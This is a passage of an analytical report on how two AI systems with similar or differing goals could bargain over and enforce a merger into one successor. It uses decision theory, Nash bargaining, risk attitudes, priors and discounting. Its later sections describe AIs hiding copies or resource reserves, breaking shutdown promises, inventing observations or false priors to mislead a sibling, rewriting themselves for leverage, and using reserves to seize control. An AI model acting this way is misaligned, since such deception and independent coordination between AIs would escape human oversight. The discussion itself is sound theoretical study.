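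Hybrids are also possible between goals with quite different favourites. Forethought suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree on a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives an explicitly linear example. Suppose the world's value depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but nobody is sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Choosing one meaning at random risks filling the world with worthless objects. An AI that valued both might design something, probably not a duck, that does both efficiently.

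### The narcissism of small differences

Forethought also suggests that similar views may have less to trade than very different ones, and calls this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. In its example, Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Neither Annie nor Bob thinks it possible to worship both deities at once, so either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, even though they seem to have more in common with each other.

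The two-mine example shows one way this could happen. Both systems gained there because each mine suited a different product. If both had wanted paperclips, in slightly different shapes, both would have wanted the northern ore. Systems whose goals concern the same things tend to compete for the same resources, so they gain less from matching each resource to the side that can use it best.

Other opportunities for trade disappear for a similar reason. Forethought notes that groups can trade when they value different natural features or different locations, as when one group cares about our solar system and another is happy with distant galaxies. Two linear systems that value a galaxy equally wherever it is have no such differences to trade on.

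But Annie and Bob aren't similar by the measure used above. If each finds worship of the other's deity worthless, *s* is 0, and a temple with two altars only divides the floor between them. Equal division gives each 0.5, which is the best equal result they can get without a hybrid. Two siblings with *s* = 0.98 also have little to gain from a merger, but only because division already gives each of them 0.99. With nothing to trade, Annie and Bob each lose half of what they want, while the siblings each lose at most 1%.

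If the value fragility claim is right, siblings could end up in Annie and Bob's position, like Carlsmith's two camps of utilitarians, who define the best pleasure differently. Forethought says only that the effect may happen, and supports this with an example but no measurements.

### Would powerful systems end up with linear goals?

The argument that AI systems would always want more resources starts with how wealth affects spending. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an agent whose utility has two parts, one that levels off as the agent spends more on it and one that is roughly linear. As the agent gets richer, it spends nearly all of any additional wealth on the linear part.

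For example, suppose an agent's utility is 100 × ln(1 + *x*) + *y*, where *x* is what it spends on comfort and *y* is what it spends on monuments. An extra unit spent on comfort adds about 100/(1 + *x*) utility, and an extra unit spent on monuments adds 1, so the agent spends only on comfort until *x* reaches 99. With 50 units, it spends them all on comfort. With a million, it spends 99 on comfort and 999,901 on monuments.

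While the agent is poor, its spending doesn't show that it cares about monuments. Two siblings could therefore want the same comfort but completely different monuments, and behave identically until they become rich. As with the agreement on ordinary outcomes described earlier, the conflict appears only when more outcomes become possible.

For people, the part of utility that levels off is usually self-interest, and the linear part is often thought to be altruism. Forethought nevertheless doubts that great wealth makes people generous. It estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth might earn. People can also have linear wishes that aren't altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies like stamps.

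Some wishes can be fully satisfied for one agent but not for two. Forethought gives the example of wanting to be the richest person in the world. Whoever succeeds has no further use for money, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Two AI systems that each wanted to control more than the other would have the same problem, and neither a hybrid nor a larger universe would help.

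Forethought gives two more reasons to expect linear goals among the powerful. More people might adopt such goals after reflecting with superintelligent advisers. Agents that don't discount the future also save more, so their share of wealth should grow. But this takes time, and the most important decisions might be made before then.

Reflection could also lead away from linear views. Forethought notes that someone with a linear view would prefer a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed wonderful society confined to our solar system. Many people find this preference fanatical, which is one of the main reasons to believe that value has a ceiling.

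These arguments are about people, and nobody knows whether training would give an AI a linear goal. The argument from wealth requires the AI's goal to have a linear part already, since wealth alone won't create one. That part can be small, because a rich enough agent will spend almost everything on it.

The timing of the bargain may also matter. MacAskill points out that people might get most of what they want from a bargain made today if some of their wishes level off as resources grow and others are linear in resources. Once they are very rich, only the linear wishes remain, and those are much harder to satisfy. The same would be true of two AI systems, unless they could already foresee their wealth and insisted on bargaining over their linear wishes first.

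### How one goal can take over the merged system

Two systems can want exactly the same thing and still have trouble merging. Suppose A and B both want as many units as possible of the same product, but A values *N* units at *N* and B values them at √*N*. They always agree about which of two certain outcomes is better, because both prefer more units.

Now they must choose between a sure *N* units and a gamble with equal chances of nothing and 2.2*N* units. A prefers the gamble, which is worth 1.1*N* to it on average. B prefers the sure *N* units, which are worth √*N* to it, because the gamble is worth only ½ × √(2.2*N*), or about 0.742√*N*.

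With equal weights, the merged system can add the two utilities. The sure thing scores *N* + √*N* and the gamble scores 1.1*N* + 0.742√*N*, so the gamble wins when 0.1*N* is greater than 0.258√*N*, which happens when *N* is above about 6.7. With 4 units at stake, the sure thing wins 6 to 5.88, and with 9, the gamble wins 12.12 to 12.

Above the threshold, the merged system makes this choice as A would. If it faces the gamble ten times in a row and stakes everything each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left. The average number of units rises to 2.6 times the starting number, which is better by A's goals, but B's expected utility falls to 5% of what it was.

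Dividing the resources would have protected B. If each system controlled half the initial units and only A gambled, they would end up with either 0.5*N* or 1.6*N* units in total. A would get half the gain it wanted, and B would lose only 1.4% compared with the sure thing. A merged system with equal weights could also stake half, but when *N* is large it stakes everything, because A's term is much larger than B's.

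The parties can move the threshold by rescaling B's utility. Multiplying it by 10 raises the threshold by a factor of 100, from about 6.7 units to about 670, and multiplying it by about 387 raises the threshold to a million. But for any fixed multiplier, A's goal still takes over once *N* is large enough.

They might instead rescale both utilities so that each equals 1 at *M* units, the most they ever expect to have. The threshold is then 6.7*M*, which they don't expect to reach, so the merged system always refuses this gamble even though A would take it. This reverses the original problem. If the system later finds a way to produce 100*M* units, A's goal will dominate its choices after all.

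Forethought objects to this kind of scaling when someone is uncertain between moral theories. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who scaled each theory by its best achievable future would have had to cut an unbounded theory's influence to less than a billionth of its previous level, which Forethought finds absurd. Two merging systems face a similar choice. If they fix the scale in advance, the linear goal dominates when the universe turns out to be larger. If they keep updating the scale, the linear goal counts for less each time they discover more resources.

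Scaling each goal by its theoretical range can also leave the side with the bounded goal without influence. Bostrom considers an AI with two goals, one of which is measured by the fraction of all observable-sized regions of the universe that contain a certain small object. That fraction can theoretically be anything from 0 to 1. But if only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contains a civilisation able to make the object, nothing the AI does can change the fraction noticeably, so the other goal determines all its choices.

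Bostrom combines the goals partly by multiplying them. If U1 is the possibly unbounded goal and U2 is the bounded one, the AI maximises roughly U1 × (1 + *g* × U2), where *g* sets the bounded goal's importance. The bounded goal's influence then grows with the AI's resources. In his example, an AI with 10¹¹ galaxies and *g* = 0.1 would give up 10⁹ of them to raise U2 by one percentage point. His formula gives about 10⁸, or 0.1% of the galaxies, which is still a lot to give up for a goal that a simple sum might have ignored.

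Because a multiplicative merger is not a weighted sum, it can make choices that both parties regret. Suppose one lottery has a 40% chance of fully satisfying both goals and otherwise satisfies neither. Another has a 41% chance of satisfying only A, a 41% chance of satisfying only B, and an 18% chance of satisfying neither. Both parties prefer the second lottery. But with *g* = 0.1 and full satisfaction counted as 1, the product rule chooses the first, which scores 0.44 against 0.41 for the second.

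### Infinite and undefined expectations

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the expected prize is infinite.

If A's utility is linear and the merged system can play this game, the weighted sum is infinite for any positive weight on A's goal, even one in a trillion. B's goal then can't affect the decision, and rescaling doesn't help. B's expected utility for this game is finite, at about 2.4, but prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on would make it infinite too. A ceiling on utility prevents infinite expected utility in all such games, which is one reason Forethought gives for taking bounded value seriously.

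A finite universe couldn't provide these prizes, but a merged system might not be certain that the universe is finite. Bostrom mentions that a paperclip maximiser might try to gain influence in possible worlds whose physics allows far more paperclips.

Expected utility can also be undefined rather than infinite. In the Pasadena game, prizes alternate with penalties, and the possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in that order, the terms have a sum that approaches about 0.69, but a different order can give any total. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution with this kind of problem. The paper argues that existing extensions of expected value theory can't handle this distribution, and it proposes a new one. In a merger, one undefined term makes the whole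 weighted sum undefined, so the merged system might have no preference between two plans even when B clearly prefers one.

Infinite populations cause similar trouble for goals that add up wellbeing. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of how to value populations, points out that infinitely many beings at wellbeing 2 have the same infinite total as infinitely many at wellbeing 1. The draft proposes that near-copies of an experience add less and less value, so a good world needs variety. Two systems that valued variety in this way could merge more easily than two with linear goals, because each would want some of the other's favourite experiences once it had enough of its own.

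Giving utility a ceiling creates a different problem. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of evaluating risky options has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or violates transitivity. Suppose a system is sure of a good prize and gets repeated offers to multiply its chance of winning by 0.999 in return for a vastly larger prize. Each offer looks attractive, but after 10,000 of them the chance of winning anything is less than 1 in 20,000. A reckless system accepts every offer, while a timid one refuses at some point, however large the next prize is. Transitivity is the rule that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

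A system whose utility is linear in resources is reckless, meaning it will give up a sure gain for a tiny chance at a large enough prize, while a system whose utility has a ceiling is timid and will refuse such gambles once the odds are long enough. If they merge by taking a weighted sum of their utilities, the sum has no ceiling, so the merged system is reckless too, whatever the weights. The timid system could insist on capping the linear utility first, for example at the value of a trillion galaxies. The linear system would then lose the long shots it values most and would want something in return, so the two would have to bargain over the cap as well as the weights.

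## What if the two systems differ in attitude to risk, in beliefs or in patience?

A timid system and a reckless one could both want nothing but more galaxies and still disagree about gambles. Two systems can also agree about which worlds are good but expect different things to happen, or one can care much more than the other about the distant future. Fixed weights can handle some of these disagreements. Others call for weights that change over time, and a few attitudes to risk don't fit into a weighted sum at all. (Except where the text names a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.)

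### Half for certain, or a coin toss for everything

Suppose two equally strong systems can either split all the resources in half or toss a fair coin for all of them. Each system's preference depends on how its utility grows with *r*, its share of the resources.

| Utility | Half for certain | Coin toss for everything | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*r* | 0.707 | 0.5 | Half |
| *r* | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
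| *r*² | 0.25 | 0.5 | Coin toss |

A system with the utility √*r* is risk-averse, because the second half of the resources adds less than the first. With *r*², the second half adds three times as much as the first, so the system is risk-seeking. When two risk-seeking systems bargain, Nash's solution is the coin toss. According to *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002), this holds however strongly either side likes risk.

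In an extreme example Dai gave in 2008, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe to be paperclips, another wants at least 60% to be staples, and neither gets anything from a smaller share. An equal split is therefore worthless to both. A merged system with equal weights would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the difference was tiny, so the AI with the harder goal would refuse to join. If they instead toss a coin before building the successor, as Alice and Bob could with their cake, each has an equal chance that the successor will pursue its goal.

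Suppose one side values a share *r* of the resources at √*r* and the other values it at *r*². The risk-seeking side can't gamble alone, because anything it wins or loses changes the other's share. If failure to agree would leave both with nothing, Nash's solution gives the risk-seeking side 8/9 of the resources with probability 3/4, and otherwise gives the cautious side everything. The cautious side would be just as happy with a guaranteed quarter of the resources, but the risk-seeking side prefers this lottery, which it values at 0.593, to a guaranteed three-quarters, which it values at 0.5625. So a cautious system may end up in a lottery that it would never have proposed.

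### Why the more cautious side gets less

In 1981 the economists Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent when the outcomes they bargain over involve no risk. Their theorem holds for both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule (restated in Rausser and Simon, 2016, *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*).

For example, two systems divide one unit and get nothing if they fail to agree. One has linear utility, and the other is more cautious, with utility √*r* for a share *r*. If the linear system gets *x*, Nash's rule maximises *x* × √(1 − *x*). The maximum is at *x* = 2/3, so the linear system gets twice as much as the cautious one.

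If the systems start from an equal split and 1% of the cautious system's share moves to the linear system, the linear system's utility rises by 1% but the cautious system's falls by only about 0.5%, so the product of their utilities rises. Further transfers keep raising the product until the cautious system's share is half the linear system's. At that point, another small transfer would lower the cautious system's utility by the same percentage as it would raise the linear system's.

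Other rules also favour the linear system. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62%. A merged system with equal weights, on a scale where each side rates having everything at 1, gives it 75%. The cautious system values the remaining quarter at √0.25 = 0.5, the same as a fair coin toss for everything. At equal weights, the linear system therefore gets the whole benefit of replacing the coin toss with a certain split, even though only the cautious system values certainty.

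A system would therefore want its rival to believe it doesn't mind risk. It could also make that true by rewriting itself before negotiating, just as system B could rewrite itself to want a warmer greenhouse.

### When caution pays

The theorem assumes that an agreement can't leave anyone worse off than no agreement. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that if the agreement is a lottery that might leave someone worse off, a more risk-averse player can get better terms, because the other side has to compensate it for the risk.

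Suppose each system has one unit. They can stake both units on a joint project that has a 50% chance of producing 8 units and otherwise leaves them with nothing. Two systems with linear utility would agree to split the 8 units equally. If one of them instead gets utility √*r* from *r* units, it won't join for less than 4 units, because a 50% chance of 4 units is worth ½ × √4 = 1 to it, the same as the unit it has. The linear system will join for anything above 2. Nash's rule then gives the cautious system about 5 units and the linear one about 3.

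A merger could resemble either example. If it replaces a dangerous fight with a guaranteed result, the cautious side is keen to sign and so gets poor terms. If the main risk is that the successor will malfunction or the other side will cheat during the handover, the cautious side needs more persuading.

Private information can also reverse the result. Osborne studied bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to give in without knowing exactly how risk-averse the other is. One player's greater risk aversion can then hurt the opponent, and a player may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion can raise a player's payoff even without private information, when the players take turns making offers and delay reduces what each gets. By contrast, *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* finds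 that the more risk-averse player still can't get more than half if the parties divide the total bit by bit over several rounds under Nash's rule.

Rausser and Simon make a more basic objection. They show that one bargainer can be more cautious than another about nearly every risk and still be tougher against every opponent, provided it is less cautious about breakdown and similarly bad results. Under Nash's rule, we can't infer a party's bargaining strength from its attitude to lotteries among good outcomes. So if one system has become more cautious about gambles between two excellent futures, its sibling shouldn't expect it to give way more easily.

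### Caution about probabilities

In all these examples, caution is the curvature of the utility function. The cautious system refuses the coin toss because the second half adds less utility than the first. Volij and Winter find it strange to call this an attitude to risk when two parties divide a dollar, since the split they agree on involves no risk.

They compare it with a theory that the economist Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, in which an agent values money linearly but distorts the probabilities. A cautious agent might value a 50% chance of a prize at only 25% of the prize, although it values two prizes exactly twice as much as one. If two such cautious agents divide a dollar, changes in their caution don't affect Nash's solution. If both like risk, the one that likes it more gets less, which reverses the usual result. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a related view, that a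 rational agent may give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble.

A weighted sum can represent a curved utility function but not this second form of caution. Suppose A and B can either take 0.3 units each for certain or toss a fair coin for one unit that they can't divide.

| Each party's attitude | Value of 0.3 for certain | Value of the coin toss | Equally weighted sum for 0.3 each | Sum after either toss result |
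|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility √*r* | 0.548 | 0.5 | 1.095 | 1 |
| Utility *r*, but a 50% chance counts as 25% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 |

In both cases A and B prefer the certain 0.3. In the upper row, the merged system agrees with them. In the lower row, it adds up their linear utilities and prefers the toss, since the toss always produces one unit in total, which is more than 0.6. Giving the merged system the same distorted view of probability doesn't change its preference, because that total is certain.

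The philosopher Nebel argues that people who share a single non-neutral attitude to risk can all prefer an option that is guaranteed to turn out worse, whether or not outcomes are judged by their total. So even exact copies can have trouble with a merger if they distort probabilities.

The merged system could instead add up how much each party values each option as a whole before the toss, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 for the certain option and 0.25 + 0.25 for the lottery. It would then choose the certain option, as both parties want. But if someone offered the same choice after the coin had landed, it would prefer to give the winner the whole unit. Its choice would depend on when it decided, so it would need some way to commit to the earlier one.

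The problem extends to systems that handle known odds in the ordinary way but are wary of unknown ones. For example, a system might consider several probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, shows for a broad class of such attitudes that a group whose own preferences belong to the class can follow its members' unanimous preferences only if all the members maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* gives a similar impossibility result for agents who consider several distributions, even if they all consider the same ones.

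### Giving up independence on purpose

Some forum writers would rather drop independence, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, than give up fairness. In one of their examples, a couple choosing only between Boston and Atlanta would move to Boston, because his preference for Boston is stronger than hers for Atlanta. But he also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because he already gets what he wants in the more likely case. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their choice between Boston and Atlanta, which independence rules out.

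The usual objection is that someone could exploit them. If the job fell through, a stranger could offer to switch them to Boston for a penny, since they would have chosen Boston if California had never been an option. The defence is that they would refuse, because they chose a policy for all the possible cases and keep to it whichever one comes up.

Critics reply that Bob still wants Boston despite his promise, and that he and Alice would both do better if he paid her to move there. The defender answers that the example assumes adequate compensation is impossible. Another critic suggests making the couple's utility function depend on whether the job offer came, so that "Atlanta after a rejection" and "Atlanta with no job in prospect" are different outcomes. This preserves the axiom, but a utility function that can depend on anything that might have happened is much harder to agree on in advance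 than a pair of weights.

Advanced AI might not satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians dropped to develop geometries that turned out to describe the universe better. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the common claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a strategy that is worse than another it could have chosen. The post argues that none of the theorems people cite for this claim states it. If these writers are right, competition might not push AI systems towards preferences that merge neatly.

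### Betting on the cake

The weighted sum also has problems when both parties maximise expected utility but disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell illustrate this with another cake, which a robot will either give to Alice, give to Bob or split equally between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and no cake at 0. Before anyone has seen the cake, Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

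If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although they can't both be right about the odds.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the bet. With weight *w* on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30*w*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*), and halving it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the robot halves the cake if *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if *w* is higher, and gives it all to Bob if *w* is lower. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to choose between them, one person can't expect more than 20.

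Critch and Russell prove that an efficient system must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party's goal. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the system has observed, so the party that predicted better gains influence. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so the robot gives her the cake.

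The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but Critch (2017) explains in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that it means something different. The robot is settling a bet that was part of the deal from the start, not learning that Alice's wishes are more important. If the parties have identical beliefs, there is no bet and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

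### How far the weights can move

Small disagreements about frequent events can add up. Suppose A thinks each day at the greenhouse has a 60% chance of being warm, B thinks the chance is 50%, and neither changes its estimate. They start with equal weights. B's weight falls to 12% after 100 days, 60 of them warm, and to about 0.004% after 500 days, 300 of them warm.

B lost nearly everything because its prior (its beliefs before the observations) gave A's theory no chance of being true. If B had given A's theory even a 10% chance at the start, B's probability for any sequence of days would be at least a tenth of A's. A's weight could then never become more than ten times B's, so B would always keep at least 1/11 of the total weight, or about 9%. A system that gives its sibling's view some probability at the start therefore has a guaranteed minimum influence.

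Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its own beliefs. This is a demanding assumption, because a sensible party would usually treat the other's disagreement as evidence. They suggest that future work should look at how the parties could share information first, perhaps in exchange for adjustments to the weights. They also note that the deal is only attractive if the parties will still honour it after the bets have been settled, when the party that predicted badly has least reason to.

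### Should the successor average the two priors?

A simpler proposal, from 2008, was to average the two systems' priors as well as their utility functions. In the cake example, the successor would start out thinking that red and green were equally likely. But it would always halve the cake once it saw the colour, because its weights on the two goals would still be equal. Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27, so both would prefer a successor that settled the bet.

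This is an example of an older impossibility result. As Zuber recounts, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995, 1998) showed that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, no group preference based on expected utility can always respect their unanimous choices. The obstacle is "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a plan for incompatible reasons, as when Alice and Bob both want the bet only because each expects to win it.

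Whether a merged system should respect such agreement is debatable. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while halving the cake produces 40. Pitis points out that aggregating goals this way gives the group a poor result if the merged system has better information than the parties did, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together instead. That seems right for someone designing a public institution, but two AI systems will sign a merger only if it looks good by their own beliefs at the time, and a party that can't be persuaded its beliefs are wrong will insist on the bet.

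Zuber mentions two ways to avoid the impossibility that are relevant to mergers. The first, found by Mongin, is to let the group's utility for an outcome depend on the state of the world. Critch and Russell's rule does something similar, since it gives Alice's enjoyment of the cake more weight if the cake is red. The second applies when the parties rank all the outcomes in the same way, which can make their beliefs easier to combine.

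For siblings, the latter route is the more important one. If both have exactly the same utility function U, the sum that an efficient successor maximises is

*w* × (U expected by A) + (1 − *w*) × (U expected by B).

This equals the expected value of U under a single prior that mixes A's and B's priors in the proportions *w* and 1 − *w*. So the 2008 proposal is exactly right when the goals are identical. The shift in weights is then ordinary learning about whose theory of the world is better, and neither system loses anything it cares about when its theory loses influence.

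Averaging both the priors and the goals is also approximately right when the goals are close. If the two utility functions never differ by more than ε, a successor that does this gets within 4*w*(1 − *w*)ε of the best possible value of the parties' weighted sum, which is never more than ε. The cake bet is so attractive only because a cake for Alice is worth nothing to Bob. Siblings who barely mind which of them gets the cake would gain almost nothing from such a bet.

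In a discussion of his 2019 essay, Dai also suspected that the problem might not arise for a system that used updateless decision theory. Such a system chooses one policy in advance for all possible observations instead of reconsidering after each one. An updateless robot could compare the policy "red to Alice, green to Bob" with the policy "always halve". With equal weights, the bet scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27 and halving scores 20, so the robot chooses the bet and does not need to change any weights later.

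This is the same sum that Critch and Russell's theorem starts from, and the shifting weights appear when the system evaluates it one decision at a time. Dai hoped more generally that AIs would use decision procedures that still apply after a merger, just as researchers look for procedures that still apply after a system modifies itself. He admitted that he hadn't spent much time on the idea. He also ignored uncertainty about the results of unfinished calculations, as he said Critch's argument does.

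### When one side is more patient

A system that discounts the future multiplies the value of each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and with 0.99, about 90%. Pitis proves that if a merged system has to make plans it will still want to follow later, it can't in general combine goals with different factors by giving each a fixed weight.

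His example is a procrastinator who combines two goals. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, playing every day is worth 1.00, and playing today then working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the plan it ranked lowest.

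The solution is to multiply each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor after every step. After one day, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. It has to remember only one extra number for each goal.

In a merger, this gradually shifts control to the more patient system. The table shows this shift for two systems that have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and start with equal weights.

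| Steps | Weight of the impatient side | Weight of the patient side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% |
| 25 | 8% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 99.993% |

The arrangement can still be fair to the impatient side, because it gets more of what it wants early on, when it cares most. Suppose one unit of resources is available at each step, and both sides value resources linearly. If they split every unit equally, each gets 50% of the value it would get from having everything. If the impatient side gets all the resources for the first 17 steps and the patient side gets them forever after, the impatient side gets 83% and the patient side 84%. A difference in patience therefore creates a good opportunity for trade, which systems with similar goals that value resources linearly otherwise lack.

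The split again depends on how utility is scaled. If both sides count one unit at the first step as worth 1, equal weights give the patient side everything from the second step onwards, and the impatient side gets at most 10% of its best result. If both count complete control forever as worth 1, equal weights leave the impatient side in charge for 25 steps, which gives it 93% of its best result and the patient side 78%.

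Pitis has reservations about his own solution, because a system that sticks to its original plan forever lets its first preferences override all later ones. He calls this a dictatorship of the first period. As alternatives, he suggests resetting the weights after a fixed number of steps or gradually reducing the influence of past preferences. In an example where the agent's taste for play changes over time, the gradual method gives the first decision-maker 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 and still adapts to the new preferences.

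A reset in a merger would help an impatient system that wanted some influence after step 50, but by its original preferences that influence is worth very little. If the system still existed after its turn was over, it might value that influence more, because it would care about what was then the present and have almost no weight. That would give it a reason to reopen the deal.

### Which differences would siblings have?

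Exact copies would share an attitude to risk, a prior and a discount factor at the moment of copying. After that, their beliefs would diverge fastest, because each copy would see different things. But copies that disagree only because they have different evidence still share a prior in Critch and Russell's sense. If they exchanged all their evidence and reasoned well, they would agree again, and fixed weights would be enough to merge their utility functions.

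Further training could create disagreements that are harder to resolve. If one copy trained on medical records and the other on market prices, each might change its expectations in ways it couldn't trace back to particular facts. The copies could still swap their training data, if the developers had kept it, but each would have to retrain on the other's data or study it to learn from it. Because both started from the same model, neither is likely to consider the other's view impossible, so there would probably be a limit to how far the weights could shift.

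A difference in patience is plausible if developers train one version for quick tasks and another for long projects. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, developers often set a discount factor directly, but the trained system's own goals may not have the same factor. Training could also reward bold choices in one version and careful ones in another, for example if one traded shares and the other monitored a power station. This might change how a version values resources, how it treats probabilities or only how it behaves on those tasks. A change limited to those tasks may not affect a merger at all, but a habit of distorting probabilities could prevent any weighted sum from representing what the system wants.

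A disagreement due to different evidence looks the easiest of these differences to remove, but removing it depends on the systems being honest. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a system gains weight when it appears to have predicted well. It could invent observations to mislead its sibling into a losing bet, or claim a prior it doesn't have. Sharing a parent model would help the sibling check the prior, but not the later observations.

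## How could the systems make sure that the merger is honoured?

Even after agreeing on a merged goal, each system has a reason to cheat, because it would like to keep some of its own resources while the other hands over its share. As with the gunslingers in Fearon's example, there is no outside authority to enforce the agreement. The best-known proposal is for the two systems to build their successor together, so that neither has to rely on the other's promises.

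### Building the successor in plain view

Tim Freeman, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, suggested a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. Both watch the construction of a new machine that runs the code in question. The first AI then gives the machine everything it owns and shuts down. Dai turned this into a way of merging by having the second AI hand over its resources and shut down too, and he called the technique secure joint construction. A participant in a later forum discussion listed four steps:

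1. The systems bargain over the design of a joint system.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. The original systems shut down, and the new one pursues the combined goal.

Dai expected this to be cheaper than a contract because the parties have to check only once. An existing AI might display one program while running another, but a machine that both sides have watched since its first component has had no chance to do so. If the originals really shut down, nobody remains who would want to break the deal. Trading partners have to keep watching each other. As an illustration, suppose that policing a treaty takes 0.1% of all resources every year. Even an inspection that used up a whole year's resources would be cheaper after 1,000 years. (Unless the text names a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.)

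This saving depends on the inspection covering everything that matters, and much of that lies outside the building site.

### Copies, reserves and the order of moves

A system might hide a copy of itself or a stock of resources. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about who is liable when an AI causes harm, points out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge at will. Even today, a "single" agent is often several instances based on more than one model. It may therefore be unclear what "shut down the original" requires. *Environments for killing AIs*, part of a series of forum posts, imagines several AIs that agree to limit their self-improvement. To stop a member that broke the agreement, the others might have to delete every backup of its code and destroy every machine it had ever accessed. Two merging systems would want an almost equally thorough search for hidden copies and resources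 before either had broken their agreement.

A small reserve isn't worth much by itself. Suppose two linear systems have found no hybrid good, and a world run by either is worth *s* to the other. Resources in the common pool are then worth (1 + *s*)/2 per unit to each side, while resources that A secretly keeps are worth 1 per unit to A. Hiding 1% of everything gains A 0.005 if *s* is 0, but only 0.0005 if *s* is 0.9. The greater danger is that A could use the reserve to seize control later. The successor would have to keep looking for such reserves, so some of the policing that Dai hoped to avoid would continue. But one system that holds nearly everything can police a few remnants more easily than two equals can police each other.

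A critic in the forum discussion also worried about the last step, because a system that promises to shut down at the same moment as its rival can simply stay on. The critic added, from business experience, that almost every deal involves some cheating, and that the cheating is new each time. A defender replied that an AI could devise a very secure procedure. But greater intelligence would also help a system cheat. Moving all the resources before either system shuts down would help more, because a system that stayed on would have nothing left to fight with. That makes the transfer more dangerous than the shutdown.

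The parties could make it safe to transfer first by giving the successor conditional instructions. If only one party hands over its resources, the successor pursues that party's goal alone. It pursues the merged goal only once both have handed over their resources. The first party to transfer then loses nothing, as long as the successor can tell whether the other has handed over everything, so this arrangement also fails if the other party keeps a hidden reserve.

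Transferring resources in instalments limits what either side can lose at any one time. Without such safeguards, the transfer can be a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting (here, holding back resources) whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Conitzer's lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* use a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

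In Conitzer's scheme, Red first commits irrevocably to cooperating with a probability of at least 40%, and Blue is supposed to match this. If Blue refuses, Red defects the other 60% of the time, so Blue gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it could expect by carrying on. If Blue matches the commitment, the players take turns adding further commitments, each covering 40% of the remaining probability. Conitzer reports a general theorem, from his work with Yuan Deng, that players can always reach cooperation this way. If two merging systems handed over 40% of their remaining resources in each round, each would have about 0.6% left after ten rounds.

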